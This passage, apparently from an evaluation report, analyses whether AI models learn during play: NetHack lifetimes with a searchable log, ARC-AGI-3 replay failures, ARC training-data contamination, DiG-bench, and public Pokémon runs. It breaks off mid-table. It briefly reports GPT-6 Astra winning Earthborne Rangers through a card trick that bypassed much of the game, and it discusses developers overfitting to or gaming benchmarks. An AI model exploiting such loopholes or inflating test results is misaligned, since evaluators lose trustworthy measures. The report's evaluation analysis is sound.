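As on ARC-AGI-3, the researchers compared the agent with and without PRO-LONG's searchable log. The log carried over from game to game, and by the fifth game it could cover more than 24,000 actions. The researchers ran 10 lifetimes of each version with GPT-5.6 in Codex, and 15 of each with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in a much simpler harness. They took the highest BALROG progression score from the five games in each lifetime, then averaged these scores over all lifetimes.

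| Model | Average best of five, with log | Average best of five, without log | Ratio | Best single game with log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 24.5% | 13.5% | 1.8 | 40.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.3% | 5.1% | 2.2 | 37.9% |

The largest relative improvement, 2.2 times, belongs to the weaker model. The log's modest advantage in first games grew as the lifetimes went on.

The NetHack agents without a log could keep notes from their earlier attempts, but most of their lifetimes stayed near the bottom of the scale. As in the July results on EBR-bench, models that depended on their own notes gained little from repeated play. Agents with a log gained more in NetHack, and a log might also have helped in Earthborne Rangers. Epoch AI tried code execution, Claude Code and Codex in a few informal experiments before July and saw no significant improvement, so coding tools alone were apparently not enough.

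### Why the best of five rises without learning

Best scores tend to rise with the number of tries, as the NetHack records showed, even if the player learns nothing. If p is the chance of a good game on each independent try, the chance of at least one good game in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that doesn't learn and has a 20% chance of success on each try has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of succeeding at least once in five tries. A chart of the best score so far can only rise or stay level, so the rising curve in Fox and colleagues' results is not by itself evidence of learning.

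Giving both versions five games reduced this problem but didn't remove it completely. Suppose two agents, X and Y, learn nothing. Each scores 30% in a good game and 5% in any other, but Y has good games twice as often as X.

| | Chance of a good game | Average of single games | Average best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 10% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Agent Y | 20% | 10.0% | 21.8% |

Agent Y's lead grows from 2.5 points after one game to 6.6 after five, although neither agent retains any information. The same widening could appear if the log merely made an agent somewhat better at each game.

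Other details make learning the more likely explanation. The best of GPT-5.6's ten first games with the log scored 25.66%. After five games, the best score in each lifetime averaged 24.5%, almost as high. If later games had been no better than first games, five games would have had only about a 41% chance of including one as good as the best in ten. The average should then have been well below 25.66%, particularly since first games were generally weak.

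The order of the scores supports the same conclusion. Several lifetimes with the log began with one or two games below 5% and later reached 20% to 40%. Luck alone should produce this pattern no more often than the reverse, a good early game followed by poor ones. A simpler measure would be the average score of the fifth games minus the average score of the first games. Extra tries can't inflate that difference, because each average uses one game per lifetime.

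The record scores need the most care because they show what an agent with a log managed at least once, and are poor evidence of how much it typically learned. GPT-5.6's 40.8% with the log was the best of up to 50 games, and Kimi's 37.9% was the best of up to 75. Fox and colleagues compare these with GPT-6 Astra's 20.61%, the best of five independent games.

### Remembering one dungeon

All five games in a lifetime used the same seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, so the agent faced the same dungeon each time. Fox and colleagues told the agent this in the prompt after each death.

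An agent that plays the same game repeatedly may learn general lessons that are useful in any dungeon, such as that fighting a troll at low health is a bad idea. It may also learn details that are useful only in games with the same seed, such as that the stairs on level 2 are in the north-east corner or that a ruby potion heals. When the seed is fixed, the agent can record these details in its own log and use them in later games, although no outside guide could have supplied them.

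An agent that memorises a route through one dungeon and an agent that learns when to retreat have both learned within the run, but only the second will do better in a new dungeon. A higher best score in a lifetime doesn't show how much of each kind of knowledge an agent has gained. The experiment could have tested this with a sixth game on a new seed, played once by the agent with its log and once by a fresh copy. If the experienced agent did better, it would have learned something about NetHack in general.

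EBR-bench has a milder form of the same problem. Every playthrough covers the same five days and has the same 21 objectives, so a model could complete several of them by writing down where it found each one. That would be real learning, and useful for repeating the same task, but it would not show that the model had become better at managing fatigue or building decks. Epoch AI could test for that improvement by letting models practise on the first five days of the campaign and then scoring them on the next five, where a list of old locations would help much less.

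## What recorded play shows about how models learn or fail to

A learning gain shows that practice helped a model, but not what the model learned. A score of zero is even less informative, because the model may have understood nothing or may have been one step from the solution. Testers can find out more by reading the record of a run, which lists every action and board and often includes text the model wrote as it played.

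A list of actions alone doesn't show why a player took them. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* that someone who keeps pushing the same object may be running an experiment, carrying out a solution or clinging to a mistaken belief. They asked people to think aloud while playing the public ARC-AGI-3 games, then matched what the players said to what they did. A model's written reasoning can also help explain its actions, although neither people nor models put everything that guides them into words.

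### The replay study of May 2026

ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had both scored below 0.5% on the semi-private games. It wrote a correct strategy for each public game, and coding agents compared the models' reasoning with that strategy to find where each run went wrong. People then checked the findings.

ARC Prize describes three common failures and names one as the most frequent, but it gives no counts and illustrates them with only a few runs. It also doesn't report how often the coding agents misread a transcript. Liu and colleagues did measure this for a similar task. They had GPT-5.6 Sol judge when each player first understood a rule, and found 97 of the 100 judgements they reviewed correct. That is encouraging, but judging whether someone understood a particular rule is easier than judging why a whole run failed.

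Another weakness of the GPT-5.5 evidence is that the model's explanations and its official score come from different runs. The model did not return its reasoning in the standard tests, so ARC Prize ran it again in an "analysis mode" designed to make it describe how it interpreted the game and what it would try next. A model may also play differently when it has to explain itself.

### An effect without a rule

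In the game cd82, the player has a container of paint and must recreate a target shown in the top-left corner. By its fourth action, Opus 4.7 had identified the control that rotated the container. By its sixth, it had observed another control pour or dip paint. The solution is to rotate the container the right way and then dip it, but Opus never combined the two observations into this plan, and it scored 0%.

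ARC Prize describes this failure as seeing a true local effect but forming a false model of the world, and found it more often than any other. Opus identified each control's effect but not its purpose. It missed the rule that the container's rotation determines which side receives the paint.

Opus made a related mistake in cn04, where the player has to join pieces at their connectors. By step 23 it had correctly worked out that the controls let it rotate a piece and then place it. But it misunderstood the goal and tried to make whole shapes overlap, and by step 60 it was treating changes in the top row of the screen as progress.

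### The wrong game

In ls20, the player carries a symbol and must transform it to match a target. GPT-5.5 mistook the game for Breakout, an arcade game in which a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, and scored 0%. It compared cd82 to falling sand and to Flood-It, a puzzle about filling a board with colour. ARC Prize found that the two models also compared the games to Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and several others.

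A wrong analogy hinders learning because it determines which experiments the agent tries. An agent that mistakes a bar for a paddle will mostly slide it from side to side and learn little about the rest of the board. Sarafian, Kaplun and colleagues (2026) describe this as a feedback loop in *Workspace Optimization*. They argue that a frozen model's knowledge of video games can help it play competently within a few hundred moves, but when that knowledge misleads the model, every later action reinforces the mistake.

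People and models that complete games draw analogies, as failing models do. Liu and colleagues found analogies in 37 of 144 games completed by people and in 26 of 119 completed by models with specially built harnesses. One person took an object for a teleport pipe like those in Mario games, tried it, and dropped the idea when it didn't work as one. One model compared its game to peg solitaire and went on to complete it. So an analogy seems to hurt mainly when a player holds on to it despite contrary evidence from the game. But Liu and colleagues analysed only completed games, so their figures can't show how often an analogy makes a run fail.

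### A win for the wrong reason

Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions despite misunderstanding the game, so its score alone was misleading. Its reasoning shows that it believed a click teleported the active character. GPT-5.5 correctly described a second character that the player could switch to, so the click probably changed which character the player controlled. The two effects are easy to confuse on a simple level.

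The second level required matching shapes and pushing things. Opus turned its mistaken idea into a new rule, that it should click each target to fill it, and never recovered. Its final score was 2.04%.

Carrying a rule to the next level is not reliable evidence of learning, because the rule may be false. Opus carried a false rule forward from level 1, and it played level 2 differently as a result. An agent with no memory of level 1 might have done better, since it would have had to examine level 2 afresh.

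### One wrong theory, or none

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had similarly low scores but, according to ARC Prize, failed in nearly opposite ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it, even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and was more likely to mention the right one, but seldom committed to it.

The difference is clearest in ar25, a game about mirrored movement. Opus recognised the mirror by step 4 and finished the first level. On the second, it discovered at step 227 that it could move the mirror's axis, but then invented rules about punching holes. GPT-5.5 also identified the mirror effect, but it kept changing its guess about what kind of game it was playing, from Tetris to Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. In ka59, it identified both targets and the second character but made no plan using them.

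To fix these failures, a model like Opus 4.7 needs to detect when its theory has made a wrong prediction, while a model like GPT-5.5 needs to pick a theory and test it. The contrast may be overstated, however, because GPT-5.5 was asked for interpretations in analysis mode, which could itself have produced more of them.

### How much was forgetting?

The study prompted OpenAI to examine GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, where it found similar confusion and traced much of it to the harness. GPT-5.5 behaved in ar25 as one would expect of a model that had lost its earlier reasoning and had to decide again on every turn what it was looking at. Forgetting could also explain why Opus 4.7 went wrong there. If its harness had the limit OpenAI described, with room for about forty boards, the moves that revealed the mirror had been dropped long before step 227.

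Results with an older model support this explanation. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) gave GPT-5.4 files, Python and one continuing conversation, and asked it to keep a written description of each game. It scored 100% on ar25 at both effort settings, and 66% and 100% on cd82. GPT-5.4 was released before the games, so it is unlikely to have memorised them. If it could find these rules, the failures that ARC Prize saw in newer models were probably not all failures of reasoning.

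Forgetting explains ka59 less well. Opus remembered its theory of the click perfectly well, and that was the problem.

### Astra's notes

Later models described the games in more general terms. In June, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 read the games as objects and systems instead of pictures, though it still committed to a wrong sub-goal. In July, Opus 5 translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. The Decoder reported that researchers had not seen a model do this before.

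GPT-6 Astra's notes in September went further, and ARC Prize singled them out for their precision and density. The model invented a shorthand for each game as it played. In the game s5i5, which has coloured mechanisms that grow and shrink, one note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. Astra planned to lengthen the first mechanism to 3, a position it didn't want to end in, and later shorten it to 1, presumably because the second can't move until the first is out of the way. Opus 4.7 had needed a much simpler plan of this kind in cd82, with one rotation and one dip.

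Other notes record facts that change during play. In wa30, Astra wrote down the turn number, its position and the direction it was facing, and noted that it was carrying nothing.

Players can also succeed without such precision. Liu and colleagues found that people used coarse descriptions in half of their completed games, compared with 14.3% for models. In the maze game tu93, one person noticed that an enemy followed the player's path and planned to lead it on a detour, without working out how far behind the enemy moved. In the same game, a Claude model recorded a patrolling enemy as five row coordinates and a round trip of eight moves.

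### The solvers in tu93

In the PRO-LONG harness, Astra began with a maze solver for tu93, then added programs for combat and patrols and a script to check predictions against the boards. In its more involved runs, Astra wrote small software libraries for a single game.

The checking script matters most for the failures seen in May. Opus 4.7 could have written its teleport theory of ka59 as a program. If the click really switched control, the program would have predicted an empty space where the old character was still standing, and comparing that prediction with the next board would have exposed the mistake on level 1. With the theory only in prose, the mistake could go uncorrected because the level could be completed despite it.

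Earlier models wrote such programs too. GPT-5.5, which could not settle on a theory in May, wrote the m0r0 simulator that Fox and colleagues describe. Astra's solvers are therefore good evidence of what it can do with a log and a code interpreter, but weaker evidence that it works in a fundamentally new way.

### Fewer actions than people

ARC Prize found that models generally play about as efficiently as people if they understand a game's mechanics, and make no progress if they don't. Before launch, it had expected models to need many more actions than people even on levels they could solve. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average.

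Part of the divide comes from the test's limit on actions, because a model that would have understood a level very slowly is counted as unsuccessful rather than inefficient. This hardly affects Astra, which finished nearly everything.

Exploratory moves count too, so Astra must have needed few experiments. But a model can reason at length about a board without adding to its move count, where a person would just press a key to see what happens. The result shows that Astra needed less experience of each game than people did, but it doesn't show that Astra needed less effort.

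Models with good harnesses seem to need fewer actions than people both before and after they understand a game. Liu and colleagues found that people took an average of 90.8 actions to recognise a rule after it first took effect, while models took 24.4. After recognising all the main rules, people needed another 95.1 actions to finish a level and models needed 49.2. These figures probably overstate the models' advantage, because the researchers told people to prioritise detailed commentary over speed, and the model runs were ones that developers had chosen to publish.

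### Better rules or better notes?

ARC Prize's observations come from three different setups, so they don't show that Astra succeeded because of its notation. Astra wrote the shorthand under the Standard harness and built the solvers in PRO-LONG. It achieved its best results, the low action counts, with the Provider Adapter, where retained reasoning made it less dependent on visible notes.

The records that ARC Prize published could also come from either skill at finding rules or skill at writing precise notes. Finding the right rule gives a model something precise to write down, and precise notes make the next rule easier to spot.

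Experiments that keep the model fixed provide some help. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, had Claude Opus 4.8 write its theory of each game as a program. Their harness checked the program against past moves, searched it for plans, and stopped a plan as soon as a prediction failed. They then removed one feature at a time and tested each version on the ten hardest public games:

| Version of the harness | Score |
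|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No check against past moves | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| Theory written in prose | 58.8% |
| No stop after a failed prediction | 52.4% |

Writing the theory in prose lowered the score by 14 points, so the form of the notes can matter a great deal. Letting the agent continue after a failed prediction lowered it most. In one level of ls20, the agent assumed it could reuse a refuelling station, carried on for 42 actions after the first sign of trouble, and ran out of energy.

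Rodionov's results make the format look less important. Requiring a program in addition to written notes changed scores by between −7.7 and +4.1 points, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Moving from GPT-5.4 at high effort to GPT-5.5 at extra high effort raised the average score from 34.4% to 72.5%. All of Rodionov's agents could write temporary scripts, even those required to keep only written notes, which may be why a permanent program added so little. The version that also checked its program against past moves scored highest in every comparison, though once by less than a point. Both studies are consistent with the view that testing a theory helps more than writing it as code, and Rodionov's suggests that a stronger model helps more than either.

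Neither study tested Astra on these games. A tester could do so by having Astra play the first three levels of a game, then giving its notes to a copy of GPT-5.5 that takes over at level 4. Another copy of GPT-5.5 would continue with its own notes. If the first copy did much better, the notes would account for a good part of Astra's advantage. Epoch AI's attempt to help models with an expert's strategy guide suggests the benefit might be modest unless the notes spelled out what to do next.

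## Whether the gains come from training on similar games

Astra's precise notes and short solutions could come from a general skill at working out rules, or from long practice at games much like those in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize keeps its test games private, so a model is unlikely to have seen them. But a developer could take the 25 public games, have a model write thousands more in the same style, and train on those. The test games would then be new but of a familiar type, and a rising score would be weaker evidence of learning unfamiliar things than it seems.

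*ARC-AGI-3* describes how such training could work for the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2:

1. A model invents puzzles in the style of the public ones.
2. It tries to solve them, and a program checks its answers.
3. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
4. The improved model starts again.

This loop can produce millions of puzzles. If they cover the possibilities densely enough, almost any new puzzle will resemble one from training, and the model will hardly need to adapt.

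The same method should work for interactive games, since a program can easily detect when a player completes a level. The difficulty is making the games varied. ARC Prize's designers often found it harder to think of a new game than to program it, and a generator might produce thousands of games about doors and mazes but few with new mechanics.

### Memorising, practising and generalising

ARC Prize separates two ways to prepare for its test. Task-specific overfitting means preparing for particular public games, by training on them or by building a harness around them. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by training on generated lookalikes. A model could also do better because it has become better at finding rules of any kind. These explanations predict different results:

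| What raised the score | Public ARC-AGI-3 games | Private ARC-AGI-3 games | Hidden-rule games in other formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising the public games | Large gain | Little or no gain | No gain |
| Practising on lookalikes | Large gain | Some gain, depending on how similar the games are | Little gain |
| Getting better at finding rules | Gain | Gain | Gain |

A model trained on similar games would still have to learn some things during play, such as which cells are walls in the new game and what a given switch does. Astra's score at low effort rose from 17.5% to 98.0% when the harness preserved more of what the model had worked out. If Astra had already known the rules from training, better memory would probably have helped much less.

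Practice could still shorten the search, because a model trained on hundreds of mirrors, switches and patrols may need only a move or two to identify which one it is facing. Astra's low action counts are consistent with this explanation, but also with better reasoning. The difference matters under Chollet's definition of intelligence, which counts practice on similar games as experience.

### ARC puzzles in earlier training data

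OpenAI trained o3 on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1 before the model scored 75.7% on the semi-private set in December 2024, according to an announcement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). This was legitimate, because ARC Prize provides those puzzles to teach solvers the basic concepts. Contest teams have also trained on generated puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVARC, which won the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2 with 24.03%, used them heavily.

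There is also evidence of undisclosed training on ARC puzzles. People see these puzzles as coloured grids, while models receive them as grids of digits, with each digit standing for a colour. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt did not mention ARC or colours, but the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. Both match ARC's colour code. Even a model that knew the ten colours but not which digit each stood for would have had a 1 in 90 chance of guessing both correctly.

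The colour code is strong evidence that the model had encountered ARC data, but weak evidence that a developer deliberately trained it on similar puzzles. The original puzzles have been public since 2019, so the model could have learned the code from ordinary web pages. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell whether the overfitting was intentional or how much it helped.

According to a passage quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Chollet believes OpenAI spent "tens of millions" on compute in 2025 to train models for ARC-AGI-2, using extra puzzles generated from the public ones. This is a second-hand report of a belief, so it is weaker evidence than the colour code.

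### What ARC Prize can and cannot rule out

ARC Prize responded by making the private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones and by keeping public-set scores off its official leaderboard. Making the private games different seems to have had some effect, since one winner of a June contest prize told ARC Prize that checks on the public games had not reliably predicted the leaderboard score. Excluding public-set scores also guards against generous scoring. Zeng and colleagues reached their near-perfect public score partly by using a second model to rerun every game that scored below 80 and keeping the better result.

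Neither precaution can detect whether a model was trained on similar games. ARC Prize wants its leaderboard to discount gains from targeting the test, but it accesses companies' models through an interface, so it can choose the prompt and the harness but can't inspect the training data.

OpenAI's public statements and ARC Prize's analysis of Astra don't establish whether Astra trained on generated grid games, or how closely any such games resembled the test. In a footnote to the Astra announcement, OpenAI says that its changes to the harness "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but those changes affect how the model remembers a game during the test, not what it trained on beforehand. ARC Prize's analysis doesn't discuss the training data. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra impressive but says that the key question is how robustly it can build models of new games,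 and that too little is known about how the system works.

OpenAI did test for contamination in another field, and the results show why the question is hard to answer from one set of scores. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the older flaws may have appeared in training data, OpenAI built a second version using flaws from the previous three months.

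| Model | Original ExploitBench | Version with recent flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

Astra's and Sol's scores both fell steeply, perhaps because contamination had inflated the earlier scores or because the recent flaws were harder to exploit. But Astra's lead over Sol grew from 21.5 to 33.5 points. Familiar test material can inflate every model's score without being the reason the newer model does better. The same could be true of ARC-AGI-3, which is why games in other formats are useful.

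### DiG-bench

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 70 handmade games that also hide their rules and goals but have no large grid. The player sees a short string of characters, usually on one line, and responds by pressing a key. Most games have fewer than ten possible actions. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, Knaves tell the truth when Knights outnumber them.

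Many games have a creative mode, where experiments don't use up the level's limited steps. The test doesn't penalise exploration within the step limit, whereas ARC-AGI-3 counts every action. In one game, a player who has learned to build a bridge finds it too short for the barrier on level 3. In creative mode, the player discovers that standing on a "~" symbol triples the bridge's length. The player then restarts the level, carries the symbol to the barrier and gets across.

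Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, the most of any model that played the full set. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18. Qwen 3.6 27B, the model used in the system that led ARC Prize's offline contest in June, won one. The DiG-bench harness kept the models' earlier reasoning where it could, and nearly all runs fit within the context window, so poor memory is unlikely to explain most of the differences.

In a control experiment, Battleday and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of each game's rules and goal, with no advice on strategy. Gemini won 69 games, up from 18 without the description, and almost stopped using creative mode. Since Gemini could win nearly every game once it knew the rules, Opus 5's lead of 32 games probably came mostly from being better at working out the rules.

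Opus 5 also outscored Gemini 3.1 Pro on ARC-AGI-3, by 30.2% to 0.4%. If that lead came only from practice on coloured grids, Opus 5 should have had little advantage on DiG-bench's strings of text. The DiG-bench results are therefore evidence against the narrowest form of the objection, but the comparison covers only two models, from different companies, and most results come from a single run per game.

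Training on similar games could still explain the gains in a broader sense. Battleday and colleagues themselves speculate that models do well at such games because developers now train them on a vast range of environments. Many short games would then share features with several games the model has already practised, even if none of those used this exact format. If so, the skill would apply across small puzzle games but might not extend to tasks that differ more or take weeks. It would still be useful, and an evaluator couldn't dismiss it as memorised answers.

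Results on the hardest games suggest that the skill had limits in August. Only 9 of the 20 games in the top two of the seven difficulty tiers were usually beaten by at least one model in the basic harness. Every game was won by at least one person on a first attempt. But the human players were mostly people who enjoy puzzles, and some games took more than an hour, so this doesn't show that an average person would beat the models.

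DiG-bench also includes a result that supports the sceptics. Battleday and colleagues made text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level, averaging 29 steps per level against 47 for people. The same model scored 0.4% on the official test in March. The comparison is crude, because the text versions simplified some of the spatial logic and the harness gave the model a better memory. But it suggests that an older model could already find rules of roughly this difficulty, and that much of its difficulty on the official test came from the grid format or the harness. If so, practice with grids could have raised later scores without making models much better at discovering rules.

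The largest jump on ARC-AGI-3, from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's score, has not yet been compared with results on text games. Battleday and colleagues finished their model runs on August 11, three weeks before Astra came out, so their results can't show whether Astra made a similar jump on text games.

### A card game and a text adventure

Two smaller cases involve games that the models could not have practised beforehand, or almost certainly had not. Each case rests on a single success, so both are anecdotes.

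The first is Slay the Spire 2, in which players build a deck of cards as they fight their way upwards. OpenAI reports that Ethan Mollick showed GPT-5.6 Sol beating one of the game's randomised daily challenges, but doesn't say how many attempts the win took. The game came out after Sol's training data ended, so Sol can't have memorised guides to it. It is a sequel, though, and Sol may have known the original well.

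The second is a private text adventure with ten rooms, which James wrote as a personal test and described in *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*. The player has to find three keys and unlock the exit. In the hardest puzzle, a crank rotates a room two rooms away, so the player has to walk elsewhere to see what changed. Models had failed to finish the game since April. In August, Opus 5 finished it in 76 turns; the minimum is 48.

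The record of that run is more informative than the win because it includes detours that a model that had memorised the solution would have had no reason to make. Opus 5 first guessed that the crank turned the entrance hall, but went to look and found nothing different. It then guessed that the crank opened a gold lock, and found that this was wrong too. On the way back it noticed an open passage to the north and corrected its account of what the crank did. It also went through three wrong theories about a magnifying glass.

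But Opus 5 had help from James's harness, which made the model state its hypotheses and decide which action would best test them. The harness also kept a map and a diagram of causes and effects. James had changed it the night before the win, so the success can't be credited to the new model alone. Text adventures are also an old genre, and keys, cranks and riddles are among their most common elements. The case shows that a model learned how one new game works, but it probably already knew that type of game.

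### Astra's gains at two unrelated games

Astra improved on ARC-AGI-3 and Earthborne Rangers at the same time. Practice on grid puzzles should help little with a long card game, so a general improvement seems like the simpler explanation for both gains.

The card that Epoch AI later banned weakens this argument considerably. Astra's many perfect scores at Earthborne Rangers came from reusing one good idea, a trick with that card, so they count as one sign of better play rather than many. Because the trick bypassed much of the game, the scores are also little evidence that Astra had become better at the rest.

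Still, earlier models had used the card much less effectively. Astra had to see what the card made possible and plan a whole game around it, and it is unlikely to have learned that kind of reasoning from practice on coloured grids. So the two jumps are modest evidence that Astra reasons better in unfamiliar settings, but weaker evidence that it learns better from experience, since it may have found the trick before its first game.

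Astra also improved on a task outside games. On SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code, success on the first attempt rose from 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 88.0% for Astra. That task resembles finding a hidden rule, though OpenAI may have trained for it separately. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was 55 points higher than Sol's, but its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, was only 0.3 points higher, at 61.2 against 60.9. This suggests that the improvement was fairly specific, even if it was wider than one type of game.

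### A test that would decide the matter

A better test would use several unrelated types of new game, such as grid puzzles, strings of text, card games and simulated machines. Different designers would make the games after the developers finished training the models. Testers would run older and newer models on the same games with the same harness, and then retire the games.

If a newer model improved greatly on grid games but hardly at all on other types, the likely reason would be training on similar games. Roughly equal gains on every type would suggest a general skill, or at least training so broad that the distinction matters less in practice. Each model should also play some games with the rules supplied, as Gemini did in DiG-bench, so that testers could tell whether it had become better at discovering the rules or at playing well once it knew them.

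Each game would have to be retired after one use because every test through a company's interface exposes the game to that company. Even without seeing the test, a developer could submit several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best. Retiring the games would keep both problems from building up across tests.

Such a test would take a lot of work to build. With 20 games of each type and a win rate near 50%, a model's score on one type would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so only large differences would be convincing. ARC Prize tried out about three candidate games for each one it kept, and a single-use test would need new games each time it was run. An easier first step would be to run Astra and its successors on the 49 DiG-bench games that remain private.

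## Public Pokémon runs and the pace of improvement

Language models have a longer public record of playing Pokémon than any other kind of game. Developers have streamed the models' attempts since early 2025. The models already knew the games from published guides, so if familiarity speeds up progress, Pokémon scores should have risen sooner or more steeply than scores on games with hidden rules.

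In a Pokémon game, the player crosses a region of towns, roads and caves, catching creatures and training them to fight. They win badges from gym leaders, then finally beat four expert trainers called the Elite Four and a champion. Red and Blue are nearly identical Game Boy originals, FireRed is a remake of Red, and Crystal is a longer sequel. Most projects count steps. In one step, the model looks at the game, reasons and sends one or more button presses.

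### From the third gym to playing by sight alone

David Hershey of Anthropic began Claude Plays Pokémon as a side project around June 2024. He wanted to see how Claude handled work over a very long period, as Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* reports. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first model on the stream, took roughly 35,000 actions to get near the third of eight gyms. *Research Notes*, an account of tests with Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, calls these early models' vision of Pokémon Red "Really Bad" and estimates that getting Claude through Mt. Moon, an early cave, might take 50,000 steps and cost $1,500.

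Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, with much more help. Joel Zhang, an engineer unaffiliated with Google, built its harness. According to The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue*, the harness read data from the game's memory and kept a text map of explored areas. Gemini could also call on two other copies of itself, one to plan routes and one to solve boulder puzzles.

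Zhang also changed the harness during the run. He said he gave no walkthroughs, but *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* quotes one exception: he told Gemini to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. Part of the credit for the first victory therefore goes to Zhang, who could see where the model was failing. His project page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), announced a second run without interruptions from May 17.

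In the cleanest comparison among public Pokémon runs, Zhang later raced Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro through Pokémon Crystal in the same harness (*Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*). Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with "Operation Zombie Phoenix"* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had four badges when Gemini 3 Pro had all 16 and had beaten the game's hidden final opponent.

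Claude took longer to finish, largely because its harness gave it less help. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* argues that this made Claude's run the best test of the underlying models. The main runs are listed below.

| Date | Model and game | Result | What the harness supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Red | Near the third gym after about 35,000 actions | Memory data, navigation tool, notes, a second Claude as critic |
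| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue | Finished in more than 800 hours | Memory data, text map, route and boulder helpers |
| Mid-2025 | o3, Red | Finished in 18,184 steps | More help than Claude's |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, Red | Finished in 6,470 steps | More help than Claude's |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.1, Crystal | Finished in 9,454 steps and 108 hours | Fairly little, but with a minimap |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, Crystal | Finished in about 24,178 turns | Zhang's harness |
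| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, Red | Stuck in the last cave after about 200,000 steps | Notes, labels on the screen |
| February 2026 onwards | Claude Opus 4.6, Red | Same cave after 30,000 steps, then stuck for months | Similar |
| About March 2026 | Gemini, Blue | Finished | No minimap or ready-made helpers, but the model could write its own route-finding code |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, Red | Finished | Notes, zoom tool, stored screenshots |
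| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, FireRed | Finished | Screenshots, with no maps or game data |
| By July 29, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, FireRed | Finished | Vision only |

The step counts for o3 and GPT-5 come from TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*, and the turn count for Gemini 3 Pro comes from Aigazine's *Gemini 3 Pro beats Pokémon Crystal in 24,178 turns*. Counts from different projects are hard to compare because a step may include one button press or many. The same problem affects comparisons within Claude's project, because Opus 4.7 could queue longer sequences of presses than Opus 4.6. A commenter on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (2026), a post edited by Julian Bradshaw, suspected that Opus 4.7 needed more presses overall, even though it took fewer steps.

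The same post doesn't treat the victory as a leap in intelligence. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 got stuck in Victory Road, the last cave, where the player pushes boulders onto floor switches. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder to every tile it could reach. Opus 4.7 saw the switches without using the new zoom tool. It had already caught up with the earlier models in most other respects.

Two models then finished FireRed from screenshots alone. Anthropic announced Fable 5's win when it launched the model in June, but did not publish a step count, cost or number of attempts. Hu's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* tested the claim in July with a harness of about 800 lines. On each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and could press buttons or rewrite the notes. It won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. Hu stopped at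 2,000 turns and estimated that a full game would take tens of thousands. OpenAI reported GPT-5.6 Sol's win in July and credited the GPT_Plays_Pokemon stream, but also did not publish a step count.

A run in September shows that winning can depend very little on the model. Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, reports that Jev, which is not a language model, finished Red in under a week by picking from lists of choices. Claude Opus 5 gave it guidance when it got stuck.

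### What the walkthroughs were worth

Language models know roughly where the story of a Pokémon game goes. According to the post on Claude's victory, the first Gemini run got further than an early Claude run simply because Gemini knew that the way out of Cerulean City is past a tree on the east side that the player has to cut down. Later Claude models knew this too, along with the approximate locations of dungeon exits and important items.

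Hu found clear evidence of this in Fable 5's logs. On turn 78 the model wrote that it needed to collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in the next city, though the parcel first came up in the game 141 turns later. Its instructions were not to rely on remembered knowledge of Pokémon, and the game was in Chinese. A model can still remember maps from its training when a vision-only harness keeps them out of the prompt.

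To estimate what this knowledge was worth, Hu had the same model play a fan-made game, Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, for 2,000 turns in the same harness. Its Chinese version came out in January 2026, and the model had probably never read a guide to it. Hu, in *The Brave Wanderer*, compared the two runs:

| | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
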